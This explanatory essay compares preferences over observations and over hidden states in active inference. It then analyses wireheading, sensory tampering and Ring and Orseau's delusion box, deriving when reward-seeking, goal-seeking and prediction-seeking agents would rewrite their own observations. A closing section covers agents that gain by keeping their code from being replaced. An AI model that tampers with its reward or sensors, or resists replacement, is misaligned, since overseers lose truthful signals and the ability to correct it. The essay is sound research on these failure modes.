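# Preferences over observations, preferences over world states, and sensory wireheading in active inference

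## What does it mean to prefer an observation or a hidden state?

Active inference is a theory of how an agent, such as an animal, machine or program that takes in signals and chooses actions, perceives its surroundings and decides what to do. Karl Friston and colleagues at University College London developed it as an account of the brain, and researchers now also use it to build simulated agents and robots. According to the theory, the agent has a probabilistic model of the signals it receives. It perceives by inferring what best explains those signals, and it acts to bring about signals that are likely under its model. The agent's goals are part of the same model. It treats what it wants as probable and acts to make that expectation come true. Da Costa, Parr and colleagues (2020) call this an optimism bias in *Active Inference on Discrete State-Spaces*.

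A goal in this theory is therefore a probability distribution, which can range over the signals that reach the agent or over the things that cause those signals.

When a person has just eaten, their full stomach is a hidden state, and their feeling of fullness is an observation that signals it. The two usually occur together, but not always. Someone who eats quickly may have a full stomach for some minutes before feeling full, and an appetite-suppressing drug can produce the feeling in someone who has eaten very little. The drug satisfies a preference for the feeling as well as a meal does, but it doesn't satisfy a preference for a full stomach, and it hides the lack of food. Da Costa and colleagues make the same distinction with heat, where the sensation of warmth is an observation and the temperature of its source is a hidden state.

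### The agent's model

A hidden state is a feature of the world or of the agent's own body that the agent cannot observe directly and must infer. An observation (many papers say "outcome") is the signal that reaches the agent through its senses. The generative model is the agent's probabilistic model of how hidden states change and how they produce observations. Its most common form has discrete time steps and finitely many states, observations and actions. Computer scientists call this structure a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.

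*Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* (2026), a paper on modelling visual decisions, describes the usual version, which has four arrays of numbers labelled A to D. A is the likelihood, the probability of each observation in each hidden state. B holds the probabilities of moving between states under each action. C holds the preferences, and D holds the agent's beliefs about the starting state. In this literature, a "belief" is only a probability distribution, and the agent need not be able to put it into words.

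Suppose a full stomach produces a feeling of fullness with probability 0.8 and hunger with probability 0.2, and these probabilities are reversed for an empty stomach. These four probabilities make up A. If an agent initially considers full and empty equally likely, and then feels full, it should conclude by Bayes' rule that its stomach is full with probability 0.8. With many states and time steps, the exact calculation takes too much computation, so active inference agents approximate it by adjusting their beliefs to minimise variational free energy, which gets smaller as the beliefs approach the exact answer.

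An agent's model of its environment can be wrong. *Prior preferences in active inference agents* (Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri, 2025) distinguishes the model from the generative process, which is how the environment actually produces states and observations. The agent has access to that process only through its observations. *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) adds that the states in the model need not correspond one for one to anything outside the agent. Because the agent can only plan with its model, a preference over hidden states is in practice a preference over states as the model represents them.

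A policy is a sequence of actions the agent can choose. For each policy $\pi$, the agent runs B forward to predict the hidden states that would follow, written $Q(s\mid\pi)$, and then applies A to predict the observations, written $Q(o\mid\pi)$. It has to make these predictions before it acts, without observations of the future.

### Scoring a policy

To rank policies, the agent measures how far each forecast is from the agent's preference distribution, $P^*$, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average, over possible outcomes, of the logarithm of the ratio of predicted to preferred probability, with each outcome weighted by its predicted probability. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

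Suppose an agent prefers feeling full to feeling hungry, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. One policy is to cook a meal, which is certain to fill the stomach. Under A, a full stomach produces a feeling of fullness with probability 0.8, so the KL divergence of the forecast from the preference is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044. Another policy is to search an unfamiliar cupboard that holds food half the time. This gives a forecast of 0.5 for each feeling and a divergence of 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.511. Cooking therefore brings the forecast much closer to the preference.

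Active inference calls this divergence risk. The full score of a policy is its expected free energy, lower being better, and it adds a second term called ambiguity: how uncertain observations remain, on average, once the hidden state is known. With preferences over observations the score is

$$G_o(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(o)\big]}_{\text{risk over observations}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

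where $H$ is entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is. With preferences over hidden states it is

$$G_s(\pi) = \underbrace{D_{KL}\big[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(s)\big]}_{\text{risk over states}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(s\mid\pi)}\big[H[P(o\mid s)]\big]}_{\text{ambiguity}}$$

The ambiguity term is the same in both. They differ in whether the agent compares its preferences with a forecast of what it will feel or a forecast of its stomach's condition. After scoring every policy, the agent gives each one a probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$, so a lower score makes a policy more likely.

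Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2024), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, collect four such formulas from the literature and ask which of them follow from which. One result matters for everything about preferences over observations. The score $G_o$ has a second reading, in which risk and ambiguity disappear and curiosity takes their place:

$$G_o(\pi) = -\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,Q(s\mid\pi)]\big]}_{\text{information gain}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[\ln P^*(o)\big]}_{\text{expected log preference}}$$

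Information gain is how much a policy's observations are expected to change the agent's beliefs about hidden states. Risk over observations plus ambiguity equals minus the expected log preference minus the information gain. This follows because risk is the average of $\ln Q(o\mid\pi)$ minus the average of $\ln P^*(o)$, and the second average is the expected log preference. Ambiguity is minus the average of $\ln P(o\mid s)$, so adding it to the average of $\ln Q(o\mid\pi)$ gives minus the average of $\ln[P(o\mid s)/Q(o\mid\pi)]$. By Bayes' rule, this ratio equals $Q(s\mid o,\pi)/Q(s\mid\pi)$, the agent's belief in a state after the observation divided by its belief before. The average logarithm of that ratio is the information gain.

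The argument needs one assumption, that actions affect observations only through the hidden states. Champion and colleagues state this assumption explicitly, and the standard model includes it.

The two policies from the kitchen show that both readings give the same number:

| | Cook a meal | Search the cupboard |
|---|---|---|
| Risk over observations | 0.044 | 0.511 |
| Ambiguity | 0.500 | 0.500 |
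| Information gain | 0 | 0.193 |
| Expected log preference | −0.545 | −1.204 |
| Expected free energy | 0.545 | 1.011 |

Cooking yields no information because the agent is already sure of the result. Searching the cupboard yields some, because how the agent feels afterwards is evidence about whether there was food, but not enough to make up for the likely hunger. An agent that picks policies with probability proportional to $\exp(-G)$ cooks about 61 per cent of the time.

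### What each term makes an agent do

An agent that minimises risk chooses policies whose predicted results resemble its preferences. Sajid, Ball and colleagues (2019) point out in *Active inference* that this differs a little from maximising a reward. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the best state, while an active inference agent tries to meet outcomes in the proportions its preferences specify. If the 0.9 to 0.1 preference is over the state of the stomach itself, cooking has a risk over states of ln(1/0.9), about 0.105, even though it is certain to fill the stomach, because the agent's preferences give an empty stomach a probability of 0.1.

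Low risk can mean that a policy leads to the goal, or merely that the agent does not know where it leads. Torresan and colleagues ran into this problem in simulations of agents that started in the top left corner of a 3×3 grid and preferred the bottom right. Six of the 256 four-step policies reach the goal. Some of the agents had one fixed preference distribution for the whole episode, with no intermediate goals, and at certain stages of learning they gave low risk to policies that fail. They had rarely tried those policies, so their forecasts were spread over many squares, and a spread-out forecast diverges less from a sharply peaked preference than a confident forecast of the wrong square does. Similarly, in the kitchen example, against a 0.9 to 0.1 preference, certain hunger has a risk of 2.3 and a coin toss only 0.5.

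An agent that minimises ambiguity prefers states in which its senses give clear readings. Da Costa and colleagues use the standard example of switching on a light in a dark room. Ambiguity depends on the likelihood and the states a policy leads to, not on whether the agent has anything left to learn. Cooking therefore still has an ambiguity of 0.5 in the table, although its information gain is zero.

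Information gain makes an agent explore until it knows enough. In *Sophisticated Inference*, Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2020) simulated a rat in a maze with three arms. One of the two upper arms held a reward and the other a punishment. The lower arm held a cue that indicated the reward's location correctly 95 per cent of the time. With two moves per trial, the rat first went down to the cue and then up to the reward. After the first couple of trials, the experimenters always put the reward on the left. As the rat learned this, the cue became less informative, and at trial 16 of 32 the rat began to go straight to the left arm. When the experimenters removed information gain from the score, the centre of the maze and the cue became equally attractive, and on some trials the rat stayed at the centre.

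Expected log preference is the part that resembles reward. Sajid and colleagues turn utilities into preferences with a softmax function, which exponentiates each utility and rescales the results to add up to one. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (2026) also treats preferences as exponentiated rewards. A preference of 0.9 to 0.1 then corresponds to a utility difference of ln 9, or about 2.2. In the rat's maze, the utilities of reward and punishment differ by four, which gives odds of roughly 55 to 1.

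### Where published models put the preference

Da Costa and colleagues say that a modeller may specify preferences over states or over outcomes. Their main formula, like that of Friston and colleagues, uses risk over hidden states. Both groups present risk over outcomes as a replacement when the agent does not yet know the generative model. Friston and colleagues also suggest it when one can put numbers only on preferences about outcomes.

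In practice, preferences are more often defined over observations. Friston and colleagues report that most of the literature deals with partially observed models, in which the agent has to infer the state. Torresan and colleagues describe a preference distribution over observations for such models, and one over states only for fully observed models. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Irrationality as a Defense Mechanism for Reward-hacking*, also describes preferences in active inference as usually being fixed priors over observations. These descriptions come from people in the field and aren't based on a count of papers, but individual models are consistent with them. *Beyond the Post Hoc User Study* defines its preferences (C) over outcomes. *Multi-Modal and Multi-Factor Branching Time Active Inference* (2022) lets the modeller set preferences for only some kinds of observation. For the others,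 it sets the preference distribution equal to the agent's own forecast, which makes the risk zero. The paper describes this as "liking whatever we predict will happen".

Models that borrow tasks from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to maximise a numerical reward, usually keep the reward as well. Sajid and colleagues treat reward as one more observation over which the agent has a preference. Torresan and colleagues show how this fits the formalism by making each observation a pair of what the agent senses and the reward it receives.

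In the work on active inference with deep neural networks that Mazzaglia and colleagues survey, preferences over raw observations such as camera images are rare because matching an image is hard. Among their examples, four implementations reuse rewards, one places preferences on observations, one places them on the model's internal states, and one learns them from experience. Reusing rewards can still be a form of preference over observations. If the reward reaches the agent as part of its observations, an agent that prefers high readings of it has a preference over observations.

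Preferences over states are common in grid worlds like the 3×3 one. The agent there sees exactly which square it occupies, so preferring to be in the corner is the same as preferring to see that it is in the corner. Torresan and colleagues leave the comparison with preferences over observations to future work.

A few recent models combine state preferences with something the agent must infer. In *Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (2026), an agent forages for food in a hidden location. It has preferences over its own location and energy level, which are uniform except for a low probability on having no energy left. *Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* puts preferences on states and observations together. *Schema-based active inference supports rapid generalization of experience* (2026) keeps its preferences on observations and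 adds a separate term to the choice of policy, which steers the agent towards preferred states.

### Wireheading and sensory tampering

Wireheading is pursuing the signal that normally indicates a goal instead of the goal itself. Sensory tampering is changing the link between the world and one's own observations so that the observations look better.

The term "wireheading" goes back to experiments on rats that stimulated their own brains. AI researchers often use it more narrowly, for an agent that manipulates whatever measures its reward. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) describes the problem as a gap between the reward the agent receives, which depends on observations, and the reward its designers intended, which depends on the true state. The gap is like the difference between feeling full and having a full stomach. *Reward Tampering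 Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) includes a variable for the relation between the state and the observation, which the agent's own actions can alter.

The standard active inference model uses the same likelihood A whatever the agent does, so it cannot represent an action that interferes with the senses unless the modeller adds the condition of the senses to the hidden states.

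Most active inference agents, then, have preferences over observations, and such an agent might satisfy them as well by altering its senses as by altering the world. Does it have a reason to tamper with its senses, and would preferences over hidden states, or a better model of the senses, remove that reason?

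## When do the two kinds of preference differ?

A preference over hidden states always implies a preference over observations. Suppose the agent in the kitchen wants a full stomach with probability 0.9 and an empty one with probability 0.1. If its stomach were full exactly as often as it wants, under the likelihood from the previous section it would feel full with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. So the agent also prefers to feel full with probability 0.74 and not to feel full with probability 0.26, although nobody specified that preference directly.

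Champion and colleagues write the general rule as

$$C_o = A\,C_s$$

where $C_s$ lists the preferred probabilities of the states, $C_o$ lists those of the observations, and $A$ is the likelihood. The rule rests on an assumption, which is that the agent's preferences use the same likelihood as its model of the world. In other words, the agent wants whatever observations its preferred states would normally produce.

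### From observations back to states

Going the other way often fails. In an example from the same paper, there are two states and two observations. The first observation has a probability of 0.6 in the first state and 0.4 in the second, and the modeller wants the agent to see it 80 per cent of the time. Solving for the state preference gives

$$C_s = A^{-1}C_o = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & -2 \\ -2 & 3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 0.8 \\ 0.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

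The two numbers, 2 and −1, add up to one, but neither can be a probability. Rescaling them doesn't help, because this $A$ is invertible, so no other $C_s$ satisfies the equation.

The first observation occurs 60 per cent of the time in one state and 40 per cent of the time in the other, so any mixture of the two states produces it between 40 and 60 per cent of the time. A preference over observations therefore matches some preference over states only if it gives the first observation a probability in that range. With more observations, the preferences that match are the weighted averages of the columns of $A$, with the state preferences as weights. This set shrinks as the senses get noisier, and if every state produced the same mix of observations, it would contain only one preference.

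The kitchen agent's original preference, 0.9 to 0.1 over feeling full and feeling hungry, is also outside its valid range, which runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The agent could still use that preference to score its policies, and the scores made sense. Champion and colleagues note that programs that keep their probabilities in tables work with either kind of preference, so long as each is paired with its own version of expected free energy. When a preference is outside its valid range, only the translation from one kind to the other fails.

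Translating a preference over observations into a preference over world states can also fail because more than one state preference fits. If a stomach full of water feels just like a stomach full of food, a preference for feeling full doesn't determine which of them the agent should want.

### What the example implies for tampering

The paper doesn't discuss sensory tampering, so this is an inference from its equations. The agent in the 0.6/0.4 example prefers to get one reading 80 per cent of the time, but with its current senses it can get that reading at most 60 per cent of the time, however it arranges the world. Only a change to $A$, which means a change to its senses, could make up the difference.

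Such a change improves the observation score, $G_o$. In the better of the two states, with normal senses, risk is 0.105 and ambiguity is 0.673, for a total of 0.778. If a changed sensor produced the preferred reading 80 per cent of the time, risk would fall to zero and ambiguity to 0.500. A sensor stuck on the preferred reading would lower the total further, to 0.223, all of it risk.

The change need not be deceptive. A more accurate sensor, correct 80 per cent of the time, would also reach 0.500 when the world is in the better state. But the stuck sensor gets 0.223 regardless of the world's state.

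The stuck sensor keeps its advantage even when the preference is valid. Suppose the modeller sets the preference to 0.6 to 0.4, which the better state matches exactly. That state then has no risk, but its ambiguity is still 0.673, while the stuck sensor scores 0.511. The invalid preference makes the problem worse because the world can't produce the preferred distribution of observations through working sensors.

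### The gap between the two scores

When the two preferences do agree, the state score is never lower than the observation score:

$$G_o(\pi) \le G_s(\pi)$$

To see why, take the agent's joint forecast of states and observations and measure its divergence from the joint preference. One can split this divergence by taking the states first or the observations first:

$$\begin{aligned} D_{KL}[Q(o,s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(o,s)] &= D_{KL}[Q(s\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(s)] + 0 \\ &= D_{KL}[Q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,P^*(o)] + \mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,P^*(s\mid o)]\big] \end{aligned}$$

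The zero in the top line is the divergence between the forecast's likelihood and the preference's likelihood, which are the same by assumption. Adding ambiguity to both lines turns them into the two scores:

$$G_s(\pi) = G_o(\pi) + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{Q(o\mid\pi)}\big[D_{KL}[Q(s\mid o,\pi)\,\|\,P^*(s\mid o)]\big]}_{\text{gap}}$$

A KL divergence cannot be negative, so the inequality follows.

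The gap measures the difference between two beliefs about the hidden state after an observation. $Q(s\mid o,\pi)$ is what the agent would believe after following the policy. $P^*(s\mid o)$ is what it would believe after the same observation if it had started from its preferences instead of its forecast. The gap is large when a policy would produce an observation the agent prefers from a state it does not prefer.

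Suppose the kitchen agent has a third option, drinking water until its stomach is full. Water produces a feeling of fullness as often as food does. The agent's preferences are 0.89 for a stomach full of food, 0.01 for one full of water and 0.10 for an empty one. These imply the same 0.74 to 0.26 preference over feelings as before.

| | Cook a meal | Drink water | Search the cupboard |
|---|---|---|---|
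| Risk over observations | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.131 |
| Gap | 0.107 | 4.595 | 0.385 |
| Risk over states | 0.117 | 4.605 | 0.516 |
| Ambiguity | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Under the observation score, drinking water is as good as cooking, and the agent chooses each about 35 per cent of the time. Under the state score, it drinks water less than 1 per cent of the time. Water ranks above the cupboard under the observation score but far below it under the state score.

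Champion and colleagues leave it as an empirical question whether agents that minimise the state score behave differently from agents that minimise the observation score. The kitchen example shows that they can. It also shows that the paper's remark that minimising the upper bound will also minimise the observation score is too strong. The state score limits how high the observation score can be, but the option with the lowest state score need not have the lowest observation score. If water and the cupboard were the only options, an agent minimising the state score would pick the cupboard, which has the worse observation score.

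Da Costa and colleagues use the same decomposition but assume that the gap between risk over states and risk over outcomes is close to zero, which is how they justify replacing the first with the second. The assumption is harmless for a policy whose predicted states already resemble the preferred ones, but in the water example the gap makes up almost all of the risk over states.

One can't remove the gap by assuming that the two beliefs are equal, either. Champion and colleagues find this assumption in an older derivation and examine its consequences. If an agent's ordinary beliefs and its preferences share a likelihood and give the same posterior over states after every observation, then Bayes' rule forces the preferred distribution over states to equal the one the agent already expects, so its preferences can't differ from its expectations.

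### When the two coincide

The two forms agree for every policy if each state produces one observation with certainty and no two states share an observation. Champion and colleagues call such a likelihood lossless. In the discrete case, $A$ is then a permutation matrix, a table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in each row and column. Every observation identifies the state, so the two beliefs in the gap are identical. Ambiguity is also zero, and any preference over observations is valid.

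The grid worlds of the previous section are fully observed, so experiments in them cannot distinguish preferences over observations from preferences over world states. In *Deconstructing deep active inference*, Champion, Grześ and colleagues note that expected free energy for a fully observed environment is a single divergence between what the agent predicts and what it prefers, with no separate term for curiosity.

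The same agreement can be derived from physics. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) derives expected free energy for "precise particles". A particle here is anything with a boundary between itself and its surroundings, including a person, and a precise one has almost no random fluctuation in its senses, actions or internal states. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (2022), by Friston and several of the same colleagues, calls these systems conservative particles and proves that either form of risk gives the same result for them.

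Without noise, a particle's sensory history completely determines its actions, so its actions carry no information about the outside world beyond what its senses already provide. A belief about the world based on the senses alone is therefore the same as one based on both the senses and the actions. In this setting, the gap compares these two beliefs, so it is zero.

It is less clear how much this applies to a designed agent. In the physics, the preference distribution describes the paths that the system already tends to follow. A modeller who sets a preference of 0.8 to 0.2 has no guarantee that it fits the agent's senses. The noise-free case also makes the ambiguity term redundant, as *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* acknowledges, but in applications Friston and his colleagues keep the term so that the agent seeks out situations with clear signals.

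Another question is whether living things are noise-free enough. Friston and colleagues argue in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* that single neurons are noisy but the average activity of thousands of them is not. That may be true of the brain, but it doesn't make a feeling of fullness a reliable sign of a full stomach. Champion and colleagues conclude that how the forms relate is still an open question in the general case, where states predict observations only with some uncertainty.

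### Which form has a derivation?

The state form of expected free energy, in which preferences are over world states, can be derived from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states. Da Costa and colleagues consider a system that ends up with its preferred distribution over states wherever it starts. They use a version of the state score in which a factor $\beta$ multiplies the ambiguity. They prove that, on average over policies, this score equals $-\ln Q(\pi)$, the negative log probability of a policy, if and only if the system reaches its preferred distribution. Setting $\beta$ to zero leaves only risk, which is the score used in a branch of control engineering. Setting it to one gives expected free energy, but they need a further assumption about the physics of the system to single out that case. According to Champion and colleagues, the standard textbook on active inference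 also derives the state form from the assumption that the agent reaches its preferred states.

Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries (2026), in *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference*, reach the state form by another route. They multiply the agent's generative model by a preference distribution over states and three further factors called epistemic priors. Minimising variational free energy on this enlarged model then minimises the expected free energy of the agent's plans plus a cost for changing its beliefs. Active inference already uses the same operation for perception, so the result usefully unifies planning and perception. It gives less support for expected free energy as the score, because they choose the epistemic priors so that the score contains risk, ambiguity and a term for learning. They also assume preferences over states from the start, so the result doesn't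 count against preferences over observations.

The observation form has no comparable derivation. According to Champion and colleagues, its only support is its intuitive appeal, which comes from splitting into information gain (curiosity) and expected log preference. The state form equals the same two terms plus the gap. In the cupboard example, the gap (0.385) is twice the information gain (0.193).

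A modeller who defines expected free energy by the observation form can recover all four formulas in the literature, provided that the preferences are valid, but has no derivation to start from. The state form has a derivation, but only two of the formulas can be recovered from it. Under that definition, the observation-based formulas are lower bounds on expected free energy, so a policy that minimises one of them need not minimise expected free energy itself.

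In practice, people use the observation form anyway. Da Costa and colleagues report that the routine in SPM, the standard academic software for these models, takes preferences over observations. *EcoNet* (2025), a system for managing household energy, also scores its policies by risk over observations plus ambiguity.

### Safer, but often impractical

Champion and colleagues call it "safer" to define preferences over states, in a narrow mathematical sense unrelated to tampering. A preference over states always yields a valid preference over observations, so a modeller who needs both can start with the states and never get impossible values such as a probability of −1.

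They add that the safer choice is often unavailable. A modeller can put preferences only on states the model already has, and an agent may have to learn the structure of its world before it has any states. In deep active inference, neural networks learn the states from data such as camera images. Each learned state is a list of numbers in which position, shape and lighting may be mixed together, so it is hard to say which combination of numbers represents the goal.

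*Deconstructing deep active inference* describes how Kai Ueltzhöffer set a preference over an agent's learned states. The agent controls a simulated car that has to reach a target position. Ueltzhöffer reserved the first number in the learned state for the car's position and fixed its predicted value at the target, which pulls the agent there. Champion, Grześ and their co-authors see two drawbacks. The modeller has to rebuild the model for every new task, and for some tasks there is no obvious way to do it. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, the player has to eat all the dots and avoid the ghosts, but an agent that sees only an image of the screen has no number that stands for either goal.

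The car has a further problem that matters more for tampering. When Ueltzhöffer's agent infers its current state, the program sets the reserved number to the position the agent observes. The preference is formally over a hidden state, but that state is a copy of a sensor reading, so any error in the position sensor would also appear in the state.

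## What is the delusion box, and which agents would use it?

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau imagined a delusion box, a device that lets an agent rewrite its observations before they reach it. The agent could use the box to mislead itself on purpose, whereas a faulty position sensor would mislead the simulated car by accident. Ring and Orseau described four agents that want different things and argued that three of them would use the box.

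Each of the four agents has a utility function that assigns a number to every possible history of actions and observations, and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The utility depends on the agent's own record of what it did and observed, not directly on the state of the world behind the observations. None of the four is an active inference agent, but in this respect they resemble active inference agents with preferences over observations.

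### The agent

The four agents are variations on AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal learning agent by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. AIXI starts without knowing which world it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. It gives each program $q$ a prior weight of $2^{-|q|}$, where $|q|$ is the program's length in bits, so simpler worlds start out more probable. As it acts, it discards the programs whose output doesn't match what it has observed and uses the rest to predict what would happen next.

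It values its options with two equations:

$$v_t(ha)=\sum_{o}\rho(o\mid ha)\,v_t(hao),\qquad v_t(h)=w(t,|h|)\,u(h)+\max_{a}v_t(ha)$$

Here $h$ is the history so far, $a$ a possible action and $o$ a possible observation. The probability $\rho(o\mid ha)$ comes from the programs that still fit the history, $u$ is the utility function, and the horizon function $w$ weights each future step. The first equation averages over the possible observations after an action. The second adds the utility of a history to the value of the best action available after it. Applying them recursively covers every possible future, assuming the agent will keep choosing the best action.

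The four agents differ only in $u$ and $w$:

| Agent | What gives it utility | Which future steps count |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | The reward in its latest observation, from 0 to 1 | The next $m$ steps, equally |
| Goal-seeking | Reaching a goal, judged from its observations, at most once | All of them, each half as much as the one before |
| Prediction-seeking | Predicting its next observation correctly | The next $m$ steps, equally |
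| Knowledge-seeking | A history that it considered improbable | Only the step $m$ steps ahead |

AIXI itself is the reward-seeking agent with the $2^{-|q|}$ prior.

### The box

Ring and Orseau split the agent's surroundings into an inner environment, which is the world proper, and a delusion box between that world and the agent. The inner environment produces an observation $o^e$. The box applies a function $d$, which the agent writes and which maps observations to observations, and the agent receives $d(o^e)$. Each action has two parts. One goes to the inner environment, and the other is the program that the box runs at that step. The box starts with the identity function, which leaves observations unchanged. In terms of the generative model, the agent can rewrite the last stage of the likelihood $A$ at any step.

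The delusion box isolates a different problem from a badly chosen reward. Ring and Orseau mention a robot that earns reward for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, and soon learns to drive in circles. A better reward would fix the robot. The box is a problem even when the reward is exactly right, because the agent can replace the reward after the world has produced it. Africa and Ting draw the same distinction when discussing wireheading, and conclude that tampering calls for designs in which the agent cannot come to control its reward signal.

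### The reward-seeker

The reward-seeking agent can program the box to replace every reward with 1, the maximum. Whether it should do so depends on how likely it thinks the box is to exist.

Let $p$ be the agent's probability that its world contains a box, and $r$ the average reward per step that it expects from acting honestly in such a world. If it programs the box for constant reward, it gets 1 per step if the box exists and at worst 0 if it doesn't, so this option is worth at least $p$. If it leaves the box alone, it gets $r$ in worlds with a box and at most 1 in worlds without one. The honest option is therefore worth at most

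$$p\,r+(1-p)=1-p(1-r)$$

The box is certain to be the better choice once $p>1-p(1-r)$, which rearranges to

$$p>\frac{1}{2-r}$$

With an average honest reward of 0.5, the threshold is 1/1.5, or two thirds, where each option is worth 0.667. An agent that earns nothing honestly needs a probability of one half, and one that earns 0.9 needs about 0.91. As $r$ approaches 1, so does the threshold, because the box can't increase the reward of an agent that already gets the maximum.

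These figures are upper limits, because they are derived from the assumptions least favourable to the box: a failed attempt earns nothing, and a world without a box gives the maximum reward. If honest action instead earns $r$ in either kind of world, and the agent can program the box while taking its usual action, then trying the box has an expected reward of $p+(1-p)r$, which is more than $r$ for any $p$ above zero.

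Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, restates the argument and notes that it is not specific to AIXI and works for any way of assigning probabilities to histories, including a single probabilistic model of the environment in place of a mixture of programs. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of agents of this family, gives a concrete example in a grid world where one tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads about $10^{16}$. With a payoff that large, an agent that maximises expected reward should take even a very small chance of reaching the tile.

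### The goal-seeker and the predictor

The box closely matches the original wireheading experiments only for the reward-seeker. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, points out that the rat increased its reward by pressing a bar, just as the reward-seeker does by programming the box. The other agents have no reward signal, so for them the box is an extrapolation of wireheading, though he considers it a natural one.

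Suppose a goal-seeking agent in the kitchen has the goal of seeing a cooked meal. Cooking takes it ten steps, while the box can show it a cooked meal in one. Because each step counts half as much as the one before, reaching the goal after $n$ steps is worth $2^{-n}$. Using the box is therefore worth at least $p\cdot2^{-1}$ and cooking is worth $2^{-10}$, so the agent uses the box once $p$ exceeds $2^{-9}$, or 1 in 512. In general the threshold is

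$$p>2^{\,|o^+|-l}$$

where $|o^+|$ is the length of the shortest string of observations that would satisfy the goal and $l$ is the number of steps the honest route takes. If the box saves only one step, the threshold is one half. If it saves none, the agent has no reason to use it.

The prediction-seeking agent wants observations it can predict, whatever they are, and the easiest sequence to predict is one it has written itself. Ring and Orseau argue that the agent learns that its world contains a box before it learns how that world works in detail. Each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the weight of the programs that still fit its observations, so a predictor makes roughly $-\log_2\rho(q)$ errors before it has learned environment $q$. If worlds with a box have a combined weight of about 1 in 1,000, the agent needs about ten errors to become convinced that it is in one of them.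 If its actual world has a weight of $2^{-1000}$, learning that world takes about a thousand errors. The agent therefore knows that it can replace its observations long before it can predict its surroundings. It programs the box to output something like an endless string of zeros, and from then on its predictions are always right.

The reward-seeker loses less information than the other two agents. Its observations have a reward part and an information part, so it can overwrite the reward and still see everything else. The goal-seeker and the predictor must replace the observations themselves, which blinds them. Ring and Orseau compare the box with human drug use, and find that the reward-seeker, which can still reason and receive information, resembles a human drug user less than the two blinded agents do.

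### The knowledge-seeker

The knowledge-seeking agent wants to end up with a history that had a low prior probability. The probability of a history is the total weight of the programs that fit it, so an improbable history rules out many possible worlds.

Suppose the agent considers 1,024 worlds equally likely, and half of them contain a box. If it sets the box to output zeros and then sees zeros, it can rule out the 512 worlds without a box. After that it learns nothing more, because the box outputs zeros in all the remaining worlds. With the box off, observations that eliminate half of the remaining worlds at each step would leave a single world after ten steps. The history with the box on has a probability of 1/2, and the history with the box off has a probability of 1/1,024, so the agent prefers to look at the world. It might switch the box on briefly to find out whether it works, so Ring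 and Orseau conclude only that it will not use the box consistently.

Orseau gave an intuitive version of this in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*. An agent can fake a reward but not knowledge, because it already knows whatever it would put into its own observations. Orseau thought knowledge-seeking might be the only non-trivial goal that an agent can't fake.

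According to *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014), the argument depends on the box being unable to generate observations at random. If the box could toss a fair coin, each toss would halve the probability of the agent's history, which is as good for the agent as an observation that eliminates half of the possible worlds. The agent could then stay in the box forever, making its history less and less probable. Orseau conceded in the same interview that the 2011 agent works only in deterministic worlds, and that in a noisy one it might watch a detuned television indefinitely, which is arguably self-delusion.

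Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, repaired the agent by making it maximise only information gain about which world it is in. A fair coin behaves the same way in every world the agent is considering, so watching it doesn't change the agent's beliefs about which world it is in and has no value. They also proved that the agent avoids actions that lead into traps it can't escape. In $G_o$, by contrast, information gain competes with a preference for particular observations.

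An agent that seeks only knowledge may be immune to the delusion box, but it is of limited use for practical tasks such as cooking a meal. Ring and Orseau suggest that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the best basis for an artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility and horizon functions are very specialised, and proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world, a remedy meant to suit many kinds of goal.

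### When the agent can die

So far, the agent has nothing to lose by using the box, because nothing in the world can change its decision-making program. Orseau described this in the interview as a form of dualism, with the agent's mind outside the environment. The second half of the 2011 paper drops this assumption. The agent's code now sits in the inner environment, which can read and overwrite it, although an imaginary, infinitely fast computer outside the environment still runs it. At each step the agent proposes its next code, and the environment returns the code that will actually run. If the returned code differs from the proposed code, the original agent has in effect died.

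Ring and Orseau define a survival agent, which gets a utility of 1 at every step where its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. They show that the reward-seeker becomes a survival agent in a special case, where the environment can change the code only by replacing it with a "simpleton" that always takes the same action and sets the box to output 0. The best reward-seeker keeps the box at 1 while its code is intact, and the reward is 0 once the simpleton takes over. Its total reward is therefore the number of steps its code survives, so it can increase that total only by surviving longer.
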